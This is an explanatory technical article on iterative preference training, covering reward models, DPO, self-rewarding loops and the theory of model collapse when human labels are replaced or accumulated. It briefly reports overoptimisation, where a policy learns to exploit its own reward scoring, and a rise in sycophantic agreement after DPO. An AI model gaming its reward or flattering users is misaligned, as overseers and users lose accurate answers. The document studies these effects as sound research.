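# Re-anchoring iterative preference training with human labels

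## The labeling loop and two ways to tie it to human judgment

Iterative preference training improves a language model in repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a labeler marks which of two answers is better, and the developer retrains the model on those marks. The labeler was originally a person but is now often another language model, or the same model that wrote the answers, because a machine label costs roughly a hundredth as much as a human one. One round's labels can help train the next round's labeler, so a labeling error can pass from round to round and grow. Re-anchoring puts human judgments into each round's training data to keep the labels tied to what people prefer.

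### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label saying which response is better. Suppose that in every round, a developer has an AI labeler, meaning any model that supplies preference labels, label 20,000 pairs and paid annotators label another 1,000. The human share, the fraction of a round's new labels that come from people, is then 1,000 out of 21,000, or about 4.8%. One prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Response A gives a short, correct method. Response B is three times as long and recommends bleach, which ruins wool. A careful annotator chooses A, and an AI labeler biased toward long answers chooses B.

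Most methods turn such labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and gives the probability that a judge prefers one response to another as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these chances unchanged, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

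A reward model is a language model whose last layer is modified to output a single score for a response. The developer fits it by minimizing $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response labeled the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. This loss is large when the loser has the higher score, so each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. If the label on the rug question is wrong, the same step raises the score of the bleach answer. The developer then trains the policy, which is the language model they want to improve, to write responses with high scores.

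Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training. As Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, explain, the comparison serves as a score. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair, a response's score is

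$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)$, which is the reward model's loss with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the learned score. Minimizing it makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference copy, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy can move from that copy. A policy trained this way therefore contains an implicit reward model, given by the same log-ratio.

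Both methods tolerate some kinds of label error better than others. Sampling noise is random error that averages out. If a labeler flips 30% of its labels at random, a response that people prefer 80% of the time wins $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of the labels. That is a smaller majority, but the preferred response still wins, and more labels make this clearer. Systematic bias is error in a constant direction, such as a preference for longer responses. It can rank the bleach answer first every time, and another 20,000 labels from the same labeler only reinforce that error in the trained model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data the reverse. This is the basic reason a small number of human labels might be worth adding to a large number of machine labels.

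### One round, and then a second

Zhou and colleagues divide a round into three steps, which are the same for any AI labeler. First, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt. Then the labeler judges the responses to produce preference pairs. Finally, the developer trains the policy on these pairs, typically with DPO, to produce the policy for the next round.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) offers a rough guide to how many of the 20,000 AI labels in the first round would be wrong. A language model relabeled 155,577 comparisons that people had already labeled, and its labels matched theirs 68% of the time. At that rate, about 6,400 of the 20,000 AI labels would differ from an annotator's. Some of those mismatches would come from noise in the annotators' own labels, since people disagree with each other too. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee,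 Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labeled the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% for general helpfulness but only 60% for summaries.

The effect of the first round's errors on the second round depends on which model does the labeling. If the labeler is a fixed outside model, the errors change the responses the policy writes but not the labeler. If the labeler is the updated policy, or a reward model that the developer has retrained on the first round's labels, the errors change the labeler too. A policy that learned from the rug question and others like it that long answers win will write more long answers, and it is more likely to pick them when prompted to judge. Its second-round labels are then worse than its first-round labels, and the third round's labeler learns from them.

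Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much of the harm comes by this route. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a safety task in which it graded its own answers, and they flipped some of its correct grades. GPT-5 stood in for a human in deciding which grades were correct. In one run the updated model became the next judge, while in a control run the judge stayed frozen. Both runs had the same first update, so the bad labels did the same immediate harm. When the flips cut the grades' agreement with GPT-5 from 84.8% to 72.1%, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points by the third iteration with the updated judge and by 0.1 points with the frozen one. When the flips cut agreement to 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points respectively.

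This result comes from one model on one task, with errors that the researchers injected. Still, the comparison isolates the mechanism well, and at the milder level of corruption nearly all of the later damage came through the judge. Damage can also come through the labeler when it is a separate model. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from its own predicted labels, and lists the spread of errors from noisy labels over successive iterations as a main challenge of such training.

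### A loop that starts from human data and then labels itself

The best-known example of a closed loop comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from Llama 2 70B and used human data only at the beginning: 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The judging examples were only partly human, since a model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept the examples where the order of the scores agreed with human rankings.

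After that, the model labeled its own responses, and no further human judgment entered the training data. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each one out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. The first DPO round used 3,964 of these pairs. The second round replaced them with 6,942 new pairs, which the model from the first round had written and scored.

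The results were better than compounding error might suggest. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% before the first DPO round to 15.4% and then 20.4%. While the model trained on its own labels, its agreement with held-out human rankings also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

It is harder to say how far this extends. The held-out rankings covered answers written by people, whereas the judge in the loop compared answers from its own model, and its accuracy on those could have changed differently. The average length of the model's answers more than doubled over the two rounds, and judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so some of the gain may be overoptimisation, in which a policy's score on the reward model rises while its true quality stalls or falls. However, when Yuan and colleagues did a small blind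 comparison themselves, on 50 prompts, the results agreed with the direction of the GPT-4 results. They raised the length problem, said they had run only three iterations in a single setting, and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

A later replication gives more reason to doubt the labels. Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on Mistral-7B and compared two judges within the model, the one that grades responses when prompted and the implicit reward model that DPO produces. The two disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first iteration and 52.5% in the third. When two labelers disagree about a pair, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates must total at least the rate of disagreement. At least one of these judges was therefore wrong on about a quarter of the pairs or more in every iteration.

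### Retained and fresh human labels

A developer can put human judgment back into such a loop by keeping human labels from earlier rounds in the training set (retained human labels) or by collecting new ones in the current round, usually on the current policy's outputs (fresh human labels). The developer also has to decide whether each round's data will replace the old data (replace) or be added to it (accumulate). The table shows the resulting regimes, assuming that every loop begins with the same first round of 20,000 AI labels and 1,000 human labels.

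| Regime | What round 3 trains on | Human labels in that set |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 20,000 new AI labels | None |
| Accumulate | 60,000 AI labels from three rounds, plus the 1,000 human labels from round 1 | 1,000 of 61,000 (1.6%) |
| Fresh labels only | 20,000 new AI labels and 1,000 new human labels | 1,000 of 21,000 (4.8%) |
| Fresh plus accumulated | All AI and human labels from three rounds | 3,000 of 63,000 (4.8%) |

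Yuan and colleagues' loop belongs in the first row. Some cases fall in between. For example, keeping the old human labels and discarding the old AI ones would give 1,000 human labels out of 21,000.

Retained labels cost nothing after the first purchase, but they have two weaknesses. The first is that if labels simply accumulate, the AI labels come to far outnumber them. By round 10 the original 1,000 would be 0.5% of the training set. The second is that they describe responses written by an older policy. Lambert stresses that preference data works best when it covers the outputs of the current model or a close relative, since different models write in different ways. If the policy has developed a new flaw since round 1, the round 1 labels may contain no example of it. Fresh labels can catch the new flaw, which is one reason Anthropic and Meta had people label new outputs week by week for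 early versions of their assistants. The main theoretical support for retaining labels comes from work on model collapse, the growing error or loss of variety in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. In that work, proofs for simple statistical models favor accumulating data over replacing it.

Every round requires paying for new labels. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference pair costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents, including the cost of generating the responses. At those prices, the 1,000 human labels cost $1,300 a round and the 20,000 AI labels cost between about $200 and $390. The human labels would make up under 5% of the total but take at least three quarters of the budget. The gap is wider for harder material, since Lambert reports that human preference data can cost more than $10 per prompt.

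### What developers do now

Developers use both kinds of data, but the leading companies mostly don't disclose the proportions. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training data and says that crowd workers still help with "preference selection", but gives no quantities. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, though much of the industry sees human data as a major technical advantage.

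The open recipes are more informative, and they vary widely. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is close to the synthetic end. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its DPO data has 125,000 pairs in which a large model's answer is automatically preferred to a small model's, another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), presents this stage mainly as a way to improve capability, and much less as a way to capture human preference. As a side effect, the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or unwarranted agreement with the user, more than doubled after DPO. The pairs labeled by model size contributed more to this increase than the GPT-judged pairs.

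NVIDIA mixes its sources more evenly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, of which about 50,000 were human-annotated comparisons from the company's HelpSteer datasets and the rest were generated. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used HelpSteer3, along with part of a public collection of votes by chatbot users and a synthetic safety set. The safety pairs need no annotator because, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains, a safe answer to a harmful prompt beats an unsafe one by construction, and a helpful answer to a harmless prompt beats a refusal. The human labels in these mixtures come from fixed datasets, so they are closer to retained labels than to fresh ones.

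*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used human judgment in a third way. Over eight iterations, it used a modest number of human-verified labels to test the reward model for weak spots and to guide AI labelers, whose prompts included them as worked examples. The reward model trained on the labels these AI labelers produced. This stage produced about a million pairs, and an automatic stage with no further human labeling then brought the curated set to 26 million.

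It is unclear whether any of this human data is worth its price. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources at equal cost and found that synthetic data reached high win rates for $200 to $400. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of three models. It never caught up on summarization. Mixing the sources at $13,000, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data, did not beat the better source alone. But they trained each model once, on a fixed dataset, and used a language model to judge the results. They did not test a second round, where the labeler could inherit an error and where human labels should be most likely to be worth their cost.

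A developer who runs the loop has to decide how much human data each round needs to keep the labeler's errors from building up, and which comparisons and rounds should get it. There is little direct evidence from people on either question. Most of the relevant experiments use a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for the human labelers, because it can relabel everything in every round for almost nothing. The "human" labels in those experiments come from this bigger model, so they don't reflect the fatigue and disagreement of real annotators, and they probably carry some biases of the model's own.

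## Replacing data or accumulating it: what the model-collapse results show

The theoretical case for retaining human labels starts from linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features. Linear regression is far simpler than preference training, but it shows exactly how error builds up when each model learns from the previous model's labels. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's labels replace the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) extended the calculation to accumulated labels in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and proved that the error then stays below a fixed ceiling, however many rounds follow.

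### Why accumulated error stays bounded

Suppose that people rate responses by giving some weight to each of $d$ features, such as accuracy, length and tone. The true rating of a response with features $x$ is $x \cdot w^*$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights. Each rating that the developer collects differs from the true one by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In round 1, the developer collects $T$ human ratings and estimates the weights by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the data. If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the fitted model's predictions for new responses miss the true ratings by an average squared error of

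$$e_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

More noise, or more weights to estimate, raises this error, and more ratings lower it.

In every later round, the latest model rates the same $T$ responses, again with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the developer fits a new model. Only the labels are synthetic, so the setup is closer to an AI labeler judging responses than to a language model writing its own training text.

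Let $a_i$ be the error in the weights that the noise in round $i$'s labels would cause by itself, so the first fit is $\hat w_1 = w^* + a_1$. These errors are independent, average to zero, and each contribute $e_1$ to the average squared error.

Under replacement, the developer fits the second model only to ratings from the first. Those ratings scatter around the first model's predictions rather than the truth, so the second fit is $\hat w_2 = \hat w_1 + a_2 = w^* + a_1 + a_2$. After $n$ rounds, the weights differ from $w^*$ by $a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n$. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error is $n \times e_1$.

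Under accumulation, the developer fits the model to all the batches of ratings so far. Every batch covers the same responses, so this fit equals the average of the fits to the separate batches. The old $n-1$ batches average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, because that is how the developer computed it. The new batch alone would give $\hat w_{n-1} + a_n$, and it makes up only $1/n$ of the data:

$$\hat w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\big(\hat w_{n-1} + a_n\big) = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{a_n}{n}.$$

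The noise from round $n$ moves the weights by only $1/n$ as much as it would under replacement. Its contribution to the squared error shrinks by the square of that, $1/n^2$. The total error after $n$ rounds is

$$e_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\, e_1 \approx 1.645\, e_1.$$

With $T = 100$ ratings and $d = 10$ features, the first-round error is $10/(100-10-1) = 10/89$, or about 0.112 of the noise variance. After ten rounds, replacing the data raises the error tenfold, to 1.124, while accumulating it raises the error by a factor of 1.55, to 0.174. The replacement model's predictions are then further from the true rating, on average, than a single noisy human rating is.

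Accumulation also gives later models more data, so its advantage could come from size alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this with an intermediate regime, in which round $i$ trains on $i \times T$ labels that all come from the newest model. The larger batch reduces the new noise to $1/i$ of its usual contribution, but there are no older labels to dilute it further. Over successive rounds, these contributions add up to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The table gives the error in each regime as a multiple of the noise variance.

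| Round | Replace | Replace, with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 0.206 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 1.124 | 0.329 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 11.236 | 0.583 | 0.184 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 0.185 |

Extra data slows the growth in error, but only keeping the older labels stops it. For a preference loop, though, the third row may matter less than the second. After three rounds, the length of Yuan and colleagues' loop, the errors being compared are 3 times and 1.36 times the first-round error. If the first-round error is small, even the larger error may be tolerable.

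Surprisingly, adding more machine labels per round lowers the ceiling. The figure of 1.645 assumes that each round adds as many synthetic labels as there were human ones at the start. If each round adds 20 times as many, the same arithmetic gives a ceiling of about 1.08, because noise averages out further in a larger batch. A tiny human share does no harm in this model because the model includes only sampling noise. Each labeler adds random scatter to its predecessor's estimate but no bias of its own.

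### The 2024 experiments

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the two regimes on generative models, which produce whole training examples rather than only labels. In their main experiments, they trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, tiny even for 2024, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totaling about 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data came from models, but it served as the fixed standard for the test.

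In each round, they sampled a new set of stories the same size as the original set, then trained a new model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. The table shows the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 4, replace with a growing set | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
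| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | Not run | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | Not run | Not run |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | Not run | Not run |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not run | Not run |

Replacing the data made every model worse. The smallest model's loss rose from 1.82 to 2.91, so by round 10 the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct next token was about a third of the first model's. Using a growing synthetic set slowed the decline but did not prevent it, as expected from the regression argument.

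With accumulation, the loss fell, although the regression argument predicts a slight rise. A likely reason is that most of these models went through their data only once, so a larger training set also meant more training steps. The extra steps can't explain the advantage over replacement, because the models trained on the growing synthetic set had just as much data and still got worse.

Sampling at low temperature favors the most likely words, so each round's stories are less varied than the previous round's. The regression argument leaves out this kind of damage. In the low-temperature run, the loss rose to 9.85 when new data replaced old, far more than random noise had caused. Accumulating the data still kept the loss to 1.75 by round 4.

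The results for other kinds of data matched the theory less closely. In an eight-round experiment, the researchers trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional molecular structures. Its loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, the loss jumped in the first round that used synthetic data and then rose little further, though under the theory it should have grown steadily.

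They also trained autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, on photographs of celebrities' faces. Under replacement, the generated faces all converged on a single face. Accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the error still rose from round to round, and details such as glasses largely disappeared from the generated faces. The model had stopped generating glasses but could still represent them, since it reconstructed them when given a photograph that contained them.

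Gerstgrasser and colleagues also acknowledge one conflicting result. In an earlier study by Martínez and colleagues, image quality fell quickly even when data accumulated, though apparently only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as had accumulated so far. Nobody had explained the discrepancy. On balance, the experiments strongly support accumulating data over replacing it, but the claim that accumulation holds error constant is less secure outside the language-model experiments.

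### From ratings to choices

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the same totals apply beyond linear regression to the exponential family, a much wider class of statistical models. This class includes logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability and, unlike linear regression, covers choices between two responses. The Bradley-Terry formula is a logistic regression whenever a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, as in the last layer of a reward model, whose earlier layers provide the features.

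The proof uses the fact that a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. With enough data in each round, every estimate lies so close to the truth that the model behaves like a linear one. The error then depends only on how much weight each round's noise receives, regardless of the model's details. After $n$ rounds, the variance is $n$ times the first-round variance under replacement, and at most 1.645 times under accumulation.

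Dey and Donoho also express this as efficiency, the fraction of the real data that would have given the same accuracy on its own. Under accumulation, efficiency never drops below $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%, so a loop that starts with 1,000 human labels always does at least as well as about 608 human labels with no loop. Under replacement, efficiency after $n$ rounds is $1/n$, so after ten rounds the same loop does only as well as 100 human labels with no loop.

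Real preference loops depart from the theorem's assumptions in at least two ways. First, the theorem assumes that inputs come from the same known distribution in every round, whereas a policy writes different responses as it trains. Dey and Donoho consider this assumption easy to relax. The second departure seems more serious. The theorem requires each synthetic label to be drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, so a response with a one-point lead in score wins about 73% of the time. Yuan and colleagues' loop always marked the highest-scoring response as the winner, which turns 73% into 100%, and the next model learns a larger lead than people's preferences support. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also left labels chosen without random sampling to future work.

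Dey and Donoho compared the two regimes on real data, and the error rose less under accumulation each time. They fitted logistic regressions for 50 rounds to four small public datasets, such as breast cancer diagnoses and Titanic survival. The error barely rose under accumulation but rose substantially under replacement. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rose in both regimes but more slowly under accumulation. They stopped the CIFAR-10 fits early to save computation, so those models don't exactly match the ones in the theorem.

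Accumulation makes the training set grow every round, so a developer with a fixed training budget might keep everything but train on a random sample of it. Dey and Donoho simulated this for 100 rounds. The error appeared to level off somewhat above the accumulation ceiling, though they couldn't tell whether it was still rising slowly. Kazdan, Schaeffer and Dey (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, found slow degradation with the same approach. Sampling is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has proved a ceiling on its error.

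### When accumulation fails

Dey and Donoho's proof fixes the number of rounds and then lets the amount of data per round grow without limit, so it doesn't cover what happens as the number of rounds grows and the real data shrinks to a tiny fraction of the total. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, addressed this case for models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. They proved that the error stays bounded even as the real fraction approaches zero, if the model responds smoothly to small changes in its parameters. The data needed per round grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

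They also showed that some condition of this kind is necessary, by constructing models that learn well from real data but collapse under accumulation. In one construction, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also place a small probability on points between 2 and 3, including a spike at any location there, and the spike gets drastically narrower as that probability rises. The first fit is an excellent approximation because it gives this region a probability close to zero. But there is still a fixed chance that at least one synthetic sample lands there. The second fit can then put a narrow spike on that point, giving it a very high probability density. The resulting distribution is far from the truth, even though all the real data is still in the training set.

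Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial. They doubt that collapse this fast could happen in a smooth model, and they think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The counterexamples are therefore weak evidence that a preference loop would fail this way, but they do disprove the claim that accumulation always works when a model can learn from real data.

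### The dispute over the word "collapse"

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict all of this in *Strong Model Collapse*. They report that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same result with a figure of 0.1%, but the difference matters little because the theorem applies to any constant synthetic share.

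Their setup has a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The synthetic labels follow a different rule from the real ones, and $c^2$ measures the average squared difference between the two. If $n$ is now the total number of training examples and $p$ the fraction of them that is synthetic, the error of the linear model is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2.$$

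The first term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not depend on $n$. If the synthetic share and the mismatch both stay constant, the error levels off at $p^2c^2$, and further data from the same mixture doesn't help. Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau "collapse".

Whether the plateau matters depends heavily on $p$. Take a mismatch of $c^2 = 0.1$, which the researchers class as high-quality synthetic data, and a noise variance of 1. At 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.00001, and sampling error exceeds it until there are 100,000 training examples per feature. At 95%, close to the 20,000 AI labels and 1,000 human labels in the earlier example, the floor is about 0.09 and overtakes sampling error at only 11 examples per feature. The headline figure of 1% is correct, but it makes the effect of small shares sound more alarming than it is. The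 result is much more relevant to a typical preference loop, where AI labels dominate.

Their experiments qualitatively support the theory. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, a larger synthetic share slowed improvement and eventually stopped it. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on children's stories, synthetic data delayed improvement, and they expected a plateau to follow with more data. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not remove the problem in their theoretical model, because the best weight approaches zero as the data grows, which amounts to discarding them.

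Dohmatob and colleagues' result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' ceiling because the synthetic labels are wrong for different reasons. In the accumulation argument, the mismatch comes from sampling noise in the first fit and shrinks when the developer starts with more human labels. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch constant however much data there is, as would happen with a labeler that always overrates long answers, a systematic bias that accumulation does not remove. Their result also concerns how error changes with dataset size, while the ceiling concerns how it changes with the number of rounds.

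Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the wider disagreement is about definitions. They read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight meanings of the term. Three concern average error: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. A fourth is a change in how error falls with more data. The other four concern what the model produces: its output loses variety, whole categories merge or disappear, rare cases disappear, or examples appear that real data would never contain.

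Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulating synthetic faces, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since the error had stopped increasing.

The regression example shows how much a finding of collapse depends on the definition used. The table applies four definitions to the error after ten rounds, with 100 ratings per round. The third definition comes from *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which compares a model with one trained on the same amount of real data.

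| Meaning of "collapse" | Replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes | No, it stays below 0.185 |
| Error is higher than with the original real data alone | Yes, 1.124 against 0.112 | Yes, 0.174 against 0.112 |
| Error is much higher than with the same amount of real data | Yes, 1.124 against 0.112 | Yes, 0.174 against 0.011 |
| More rounds of labels fail to lower the error | Yes | Yes |

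The developer would get 0.011 if people rated the same 100 responses in all ten rounds. Accumulation prevents collapse only if collapse means unlimited growth. That is valuable, but "accumulation prevents model collapse" is a misleading summary. Recent writing still blurs the distinction between this and other senses of collapse. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) use a single broad definition, declining performance, and state in consecutive sentences that purely synthetic training makes collapse inevitable and that a small synthetic share can induce it.

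Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error will neither diverge nor rise catastrophically in future models, but that rare cases will be lost to an unknown extent. Two of the four also worked on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' paper, so the forecast isn't an independent assessment of that work. More importantly for preference training, the forecast is about pretraining on web text. Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss the replacement results as unrealistic partly because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. But a developer running a preference loop can easily discard the previous round's labels, as Yuan and colleagues did. The replacement results therefore deserve more attention for preference training than in the debate about web data.

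Their warning about rare cases does carry over, because performance can fall seriously in particular areas even when average error is bounded. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct's skills on school mathematics problems before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. Strong skills tended to get stronger while weakly supported ones declined, which a developer who tracked only overall accuracy could miss. The equivalent in a preference loop would be a labeler that stays accurate on common requests while getting worse on unusual ones.

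### Bounded error, but no return to the truth

The formula for accumulated weights also shows what happens to the mistakes in the original human labels. Written out in full, it is

$$\hat w_n = w^* + a_1 + \frac{a_2}{2} + \frac{a_3}{3} + \dots + \frac{a_n}{n}.$$

The later errors shrink, but $a_1$, the error from the human labels, keeps its full weight forever. Suppose that, by chance, the first 1,000 human labels favor long answers slightly more than people in general do. The first model then slightly overrates length, and the synthetic labels it produces overrate length by the same amount on average. Training a new model on both sets doesn't correct the error, because the retained human labels caused it and the synthetic labels repeat it.

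Keeping earlier data therefore ties the loop to the first round's estimate of what people prefer. Under replacement, the model drifts away from even that estimate. But the expected error under accumulation never drops below its first-round level, however many rounds follow. An AI labeler from outside the loop might improve on the first-round estimate by drawing on other human data from its own training, which the regression argument leaves out, though it would also bring its own biases. Otherwise, reducing $a_1$ takes new human labels, whose errors are independent of the first batch's.

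## How much fresh human data each round needs in theory

Fresh human labels can eventually remove the first round's error, even if they are a small minority of the data in every round. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved this for a simple statistical model and found exactly how fast the minority can shrink. But removing the error can take thousands of rounds if the developer mixes human and model labels and treats them all alike. Giving the human labels more weight, meaning more total influence on the fitted model, speeds this up a great deal, even if their number stays the same.

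### When a pooled estimate converges

Turgeman and Tirer studied a loop that estimates the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. The first batch is entirely real. In every later round, each new point comes either from the true distribution or from the current model, and the developer fits the next model to all the points so far without knowing which are real. The setup imitates training on web data, where real and generated text are hard to separate. In a preference loop, the real points would be human labels and the generated points would be labels sampled from the current model.

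The mean is enough to show where their condition comes from. Let $\delta_t$ be the error in the estimated mean after round $t$, and let $N_t$ be the number of points in the pool. The developer adds $n_b$ new points, and a fraction $\alpha_t$ of them come from the model. The old points are off by $\delta_t$ on average. So are the new model points, because the model that generated them has that error. Only the new real points center on the truth, so the expected error after refitting is

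$$\Big(1-(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_b}{N_{t+1}}\Big)\,\delta_t.$$

Each round therefore removes a fraction of the inherited error, equal to the real fraction of the new batch times the batch's share of the pool. If the tenth of ten equal batches is 10% real, it removes $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the error. Repeated removals bring the error to zero only if these fractions add up to infinity:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_b}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

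Turgeman and Tirer proved that the estimated mean, the covariance and the whole fitted distribution converge to the truth exactly when this sum diverges.

Any constant human share passes the test. With equal batches, the newest batch's share of the pool falls roughly as $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ is infinite even when multiplied by a tiny constant. A shrinking human share passes only if it shrinks very slowly. The table shows the four schedules that Turgeman and Tirer tested.

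| Real fraction in round $t$ | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 10,000 | Converges to the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | No |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 32% | 10% | 1% | No |
| $1/\ln(t+2)$ | 40% | 22% | 11% | Yes |
| $1/\ln\ln(t+16)$ | 85% | 64% | 45% | Yes |

The schedules that pass save little human data over any realistic number of rounds. A schedule can also fail even if the total amount of human data grows without limit. Under the $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule, people supply the equivalent of almost 200 full batches over 10,000 rounds, and the total keeps growing. An average of the human data alone would converge to the truth, but the pooled average does not, because it includes far more model data than human data.

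Whether a schedule meets the condition also depends on how the batches grow. If the developer doubles the size of the pool every round, the newest batch is always half of it, and even the $1/t$ schedule meets the condition. The human share still shrinks toward zero, but the number of human labels nearly doubles each round.

### How slowly the error falls

With a constant model share $\alpha$ and equal batches, the squared error of the mean has two parts. The error inherited from the first batch shrinks as $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the pool size. The sampling noise in newer data shrinks as $1/N$, as in ordinary averaging. The slower of the two determines the overall rate.

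If the model supplies less than half of each batch, the squared error falls at the same rate as with all-real data but stays a constant factor higher. At exactly half, it falls slightly more slowly, as $(\ln N)/N$. Above half, the inherited error dominates, and halving the squared error means multiplying the data by $2^{1/[2(1-\alpha)]}$, where $\alpha$ is the model's share of each batch.

| Model share of each batch | Data needed to halve the squared error |
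|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 95.2% (20,000 model labels to 1,000 human) | About 1,450 times |
| 99% | About $10^{15}$ times |

Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 human labels, then adds 20,000 model labels and 1,000 human labels in each later round. After ten rounds, people have supplied 10,000 labels. Convergence is guaranteed, but under Turgeman and Tirer's formulas the pooled estimate is only about as accurate as 1,210 human labels would be alone, so the developer has wasted most of the human data.

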